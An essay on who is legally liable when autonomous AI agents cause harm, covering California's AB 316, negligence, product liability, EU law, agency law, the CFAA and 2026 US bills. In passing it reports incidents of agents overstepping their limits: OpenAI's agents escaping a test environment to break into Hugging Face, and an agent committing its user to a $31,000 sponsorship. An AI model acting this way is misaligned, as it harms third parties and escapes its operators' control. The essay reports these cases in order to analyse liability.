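If jurors tend to blame an AI that chose its own steps, a company on trial has a reason to encourage them. Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule began as the bill AB 316, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the text. The bill's author called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

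Those three verbs cover the designer, the operator and the user, along with anyone who retrains a model in between. But AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't liable before. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still raise any other defense and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the family in the bunk bed case sued in California, the model company could argue that the customer would have used the bed whatever the agent replied, that nobody could have expected such an answer, or that the shop should have sent safety questions to its staff.

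The foreseeability defense allows part of the argument that the statute excludes. A manufacturer can't tell the jury that its elevator decided by itself to strand an executive, but it can say that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. This is close to Matthias's argument that nobody can predict a learning machine, but it concerns the manufacturer's own work, so the other side can ask what the manufacturer tested and what it found.

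The change may affect operators most. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that a business can't argue that the AI acted on its own, even if the business had little insight into how the model works. The article advises such businesses to check what their contracts require the supplier to pay for, and to keep records of the care they took. A hospital chain can negotiate these terms, but a furniture shop will probably have to accept whatever the model company offers.

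### Negligence without a careless instruction

Many people who sue over an AI system will have to prove negligence. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 316 applies the ordinary negligence test to how developers or users oversee or deploy a system.

When a system chooses its own steps, there may be no careless human act just before the harm, so the court has to look at earlier decisions about testing, limits and monitoring. Courts can apply negligence law to these decisions because it seldom requires the defendant to have foreseen the exact accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an unforeseeable explosion that badly burned him. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the employer could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child. On compensation,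 then, courts mostly agree with the philosophers who think general foresight is enough.

Proving carelessness is a bigger obstacle. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that plaintiffs would have to show it in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is hard while companies and courts are still working out what counts as reasonable AI safety practice. Anat Lior, another law professor, replies that courts don't always need to look inside the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone.

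Lior's inference is strong when a careful company's product would almost never do such a thing. It is weaker for the answer about the bolt, because even carefully built models sometimes give confident wrong answers. If everybody took reasonable care, the injured person gets nothing under negligence law. Such cases may become more common as systems do more on their own and companies get better at documenting their precautions.

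Pearson (2026) would further restrict negligence claims by shielding end users from them, because AI models are too complex and unpredictable for ordinary people to understand. This makes sense for someone who asks a shop's chatbot a question, but it would be too generous to the owner of the agent MJ Rathbun, who gave it a way to publish and chose not to read what it wrote. A legislature could limit the shield to people who use an agent as its maker advertises it, and withhold it from those who configure one themselves.

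### When an AI system is a product

Product liability avoids some of these problems because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from foreseeable uses of products with defects in their design, manufacture or accompanying information.

American courts have often doubted that software is a product, but this is changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. It also warns that a chatbot may be safe at launch and become harmful after taking in new data, which makes it hard to decide which version of the design a court should examine.

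The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog critical of the bill, lists four grounds for suing: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, an operator could in some circumstances be held liable as if it were the developer. Contracts between developers and operators that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which would help the furniture shop.

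A system's autonomy is seldom a good defense to a product liability claim, because the claim concerns the product and not anybody's intentions. If a delivery robot generates dangerous new routes, its capacity to do so may be the defect. But the plaintiff still has to prove a defect. In many American states, this means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which requires much of the same evidence as a negligence case. If a model makes fewer dangerous mistakes than any rival and nobody knows how to improve it, a court may well find that its design is not defective.

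### Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, so older ones remain under a directive from 1985.

Under the new rules, the manufacturer pays for harm from a defect whether or not it was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. If the robot dog in Matthias's example taught itself to gallop in somebody's apartment, that would be a reason to hold its maker liable, which is almost the reverse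 of what Matthias concluded.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But the manufacturer is not liable if no one, including experts outside the company, could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defense.

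Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. So the child with the broken arm could claim, but the stranger who lost a place in the gym class could not. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product.

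It is also unclear whether bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps the distinction between information and products. The model company could argue that its agent's reply was information, like the article. The family could answer that a person wrote the newspaper's error, while the software generated its own, so the fault is in how the software works. The family's argument seems to me to describe the technology better, but courts have yet to decide the question.

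Before anyone gets hurt, the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on the designers and operators of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Designers ("providers") must manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Operators ("deployers") must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. An operator that substantially modifies the system takes on the provider's duties. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules, but the fines don't go to victims.

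The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Axios reported in August 2026 that regulators had begun to enforce other parts of the act, including duties to disclose certain AI interactions, but that the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The delay also affects victims. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, but victims can't use a rule that doesn't yet apply to establish that presumption.

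A third measure would have helped people sue operators. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume in some fault-based claims that a defendant's carelessness had caused what an AI system did. The Commission abandoned it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that an operator was careless therefore still depend mainly on national law, which differs from country to country.

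In June 2026 a German court ruled that Google is liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. Search engines have usually been able to say that they only point to what others have published, but that description fits poorly when the company's own model writes new text. The result resembles the Canadian tribunal's decision about Air Canada's chatbot. However, Google both designs its model and operates the search engine, so the ruling gives little guidance on how to divide liability between a company that makes a model and a shop that uses it.

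### Agency law

When a sales assistant with authority to sell a sofa agrees to a price, the contract binds the shop. Agency law governs such relationships, but an AI agent isn't a legal person and so can't be an agent in this sense. This matters less for contracts, because most American states have adopted a uniform law that lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no human looked at the terms.

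That law dates from 1999, when such programs mostly placed and accepted routine orders. How it applies is less clear when a person sets a broad goal and the software initiates the contract, as when Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would let people appoint software agents to act for them on online platforms. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't settle when such an agent can legally bind its user.

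The bill does require the agents not to act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, to show the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and to keep records in real time, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Software can't pay damages, so in practice a company would have to pay for any breach. If these duties had applied in Heyneman's case, he could have argued that nobody who asks for a speaking slot expects to owe $31,000. That might have given him a claim against the company behind the agent, but it wouldn't have decided whether he owed the organizers the money.

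For accidents, the closest rule is an employer's vicarious liability for employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts could plausibly extend it to AI agents. An agent that plans its own work is more like an employee than an ordinary tool is. But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and the law has no settled way of deciding whether an AI agent did.

A Rhode Island bill, S0358, would make a developer liable for injuries to people who weren't using its model if the model's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human being, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains. If a parent asked a model about a bunk bed, and the model called it safe without seeing it, a child who then broke an arm might have a claim. A human assistant who gave that answer would probably have been careless, so the developer could be liable to the child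 even if it had tested the model thoroughly. The bill would not help the parent if the parent were injured instead, because the parent was a user.

### Crimes that require intent

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and this requirement is the hardest part of the law to apply when an AI system acts on its own. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to.

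Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point out that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They think prosecutors could use the part of the CFAA that covers recklessly causing damage. Someone is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. A company might be reckless if it switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit security flaws and leaves it connected to the outside world.

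This theory has a weakness because the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization," even though recklessness is enough for the resulting damage. Cohen and colleagues cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers in 1988 and did damage without further direction from him. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even though he didn't mean it to do so much harm. They also cite a case about Porsche, which deliberately sent its customers' cars a software update that had unintended effects. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to stay inside a test environment, so a court would have to stretch the word "intentionally" to cover the company.

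Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. A memo describing a danger and strong precautions against it is good evidence of care. But the record can also support the charge if the company identified the danger and approved the test anyway, because it proves that the company knew about the danger.

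Some civil claims have the same problem. The CFAA lets victims sue only if somebody violated it, and fraud requires a person who knew that a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Rhode Island's bill would deal with this by presuming that the AI had the necessary state of mind unless the developer proved otherwise. That fiction is useful for deciding who pays, but it would be a bad basis for sending an engineer to prison, because criminal punishment condemns people for what they themselves did.

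### The American dispute of autumn 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, consider existing liability law a better safeguard. Bessent told Congress in September that safety depends on creators being "liable for what they build and generate". AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that month, and President Trump called them "morally binding", according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026).

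There is a reasonable case for relying on lawsuits, because courts can respond to what has happened, while regulators have to guess which dangers will matter. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators on September 30 that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. But the threat of lawsuits deters companies only if victims can win, and Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that they sometimes couldn't. Stanciuc reports that Weil thinks an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and still "no one could be liable under current law".

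Weil's warning is most convincing for crimes. A careless company can usually be held liable in negligence for a broken arm, whatever its staff intended. The gap in liability is wider when an agent causes only financial loss, because American negligence law often doesn't compensate it. If an agent copied a company's private code without breaking anything, there might be no crime, no injury to support a product liability claim, and only a doubtful case in negligence. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw essential gaps in December, especially in the liability of model developers.

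Two proposals in Congress would fill part of the gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would amend the CFAA so that civil and criminal liability for hacking covers the people behind an agent. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

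Before the announcement, Roll Call had described Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design". "Should have known" is a lower standard than recklessness, since it covers developers who never thought about the danger. Punishing people for carelessness is unusual but not new; Arizona prosecutors charged the backup driver in Uber's test car with negligent homicide. Such punishment is harder to justify for an engineer whose team overlooked one flaw among thousands than for a driver who looked at a phone instead of the road.

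Representative Lori Trahan's proposed Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Unlike the Hawley–Murphy bill, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

In the Hugging Face case, a court applying the Hawley–Murphy bill would have to decide whether OpenAI's isolated test environment was a reasonable safeguard. OpenAI would probably have a hard time defending it, because its agents had reached the internet before. Under Trahan's draft, Hugging Face would not need to cite those earlier incidents to win.

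| Measure | A developer that took reasonable care | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Can use its care as a defense in negligence, but can't blame the AI's autonomy | In force since January 1 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Pays if the product was defective, unless nobody could have discovered the defect | Due in national law by December 9 |
| AI LEAD Act | Isn't liable for negligent design, but may be for an unreasonably dangerous defect | Introduced in 2025, not law |
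| Hawley–Murphy bill | Isn't liable | Made public on October 1, not law |
| CLAIM Act | Is liable | Discussion draft of October 7, not law |

Reports differ on how far the Hawley–Murphy bill had got in October. Hawley's own release, carried by Targeted News Service, said the senators had "announced" it, while Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. Trahan's text was still a discussion draft. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

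### Should careful developers pay?

Trahan's draft is part of a wider campaign for strict liability. Ohm recommended strict liability to the senators. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill that would impose it on developers of the most powerful AI models. The institute mainly argues that these companies could cause a catastrophe but face less accountability than far less dangerous industries. If they had to pay for all the harm their models caused, they would have a strong incentive to make the models safe before release.

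Strict liability also means that victims don't have to prove what went wrong inside a company they have never dealt with. It is fairer to outsiders like the child in the bunk bed, who got nothing out of the shop's agent. The model company earned money from the agent and could spread the cost of an injury over all its customers.

American courts could in theory hold AI makers strictly liable without a new statute, because they already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Institute for Law & AI describes these as unusual activities that carry a high risk even when people take reasonable care. But using AI is no longer unusual, and Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

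The best economic argument against strict liability is that it can discourage companies from releasing useful models. Suppose a careful company expects to earn $500 million from a new model, other people would gain another $2 billion from it, and accidents would cost $800 million. Society would be $1.7 billion better off with the model, but a company that had to pay for every accident would lose $300 million, so it wouldn't release the model unless it could charge more. If other people would gain only $100 million, the model would leave society $200 million worse off. Strict liability would then rightly discourage the company from releasing it, while negligence law might let the company go ahead because it had been careful. The argument therefore depends on how much of a model's value its maker can collect from customers, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

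Another objection is that developers would pay for other people's choices. A shop might connect a model to the wrong records, or a swindler might use it to write scam letters. The Future of Life Institute's separate model bill on product liability addresses part of this objection. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else substantially and unforeseeably alters the model, and it lets courts hold developers, distributors and operators "jointly and severally liable". A victim can then collect the full damages from any one of them, and they divide the cost among themselves according to what each contributed to the harm. If the shop were 30% at fault for a $100,000 injury and went bankrupt, the victim could still collect the full $100,000 from the developer, not just $70,000.

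Criminals are a harder case, because they often can't be found or have no money. The Institute for Law & AI proposes strict liability for AI developers and some operators only for extreme harms, namely attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. This narrower rule has much to recommend it, because it leaves everyday mistakes to negligence and product law and concentrates on dangers where the developer's safeguards may be the last obstacle. A developer could still object that it was paying for a murderer's decision, but it would know in advance which few abilities to test for and restrict.

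Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent harms larger than it could pay for. If a company worth $10 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million because it can't lose more than it owns. Even under strict liability, it would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on a safeguard that removed the danger. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to cover such a sum and inspected the safeguards first. Otherwise, somebody has to require the safeguard before the model is released, and the administration had hoped lawsuits would make such requirements unnecessary.
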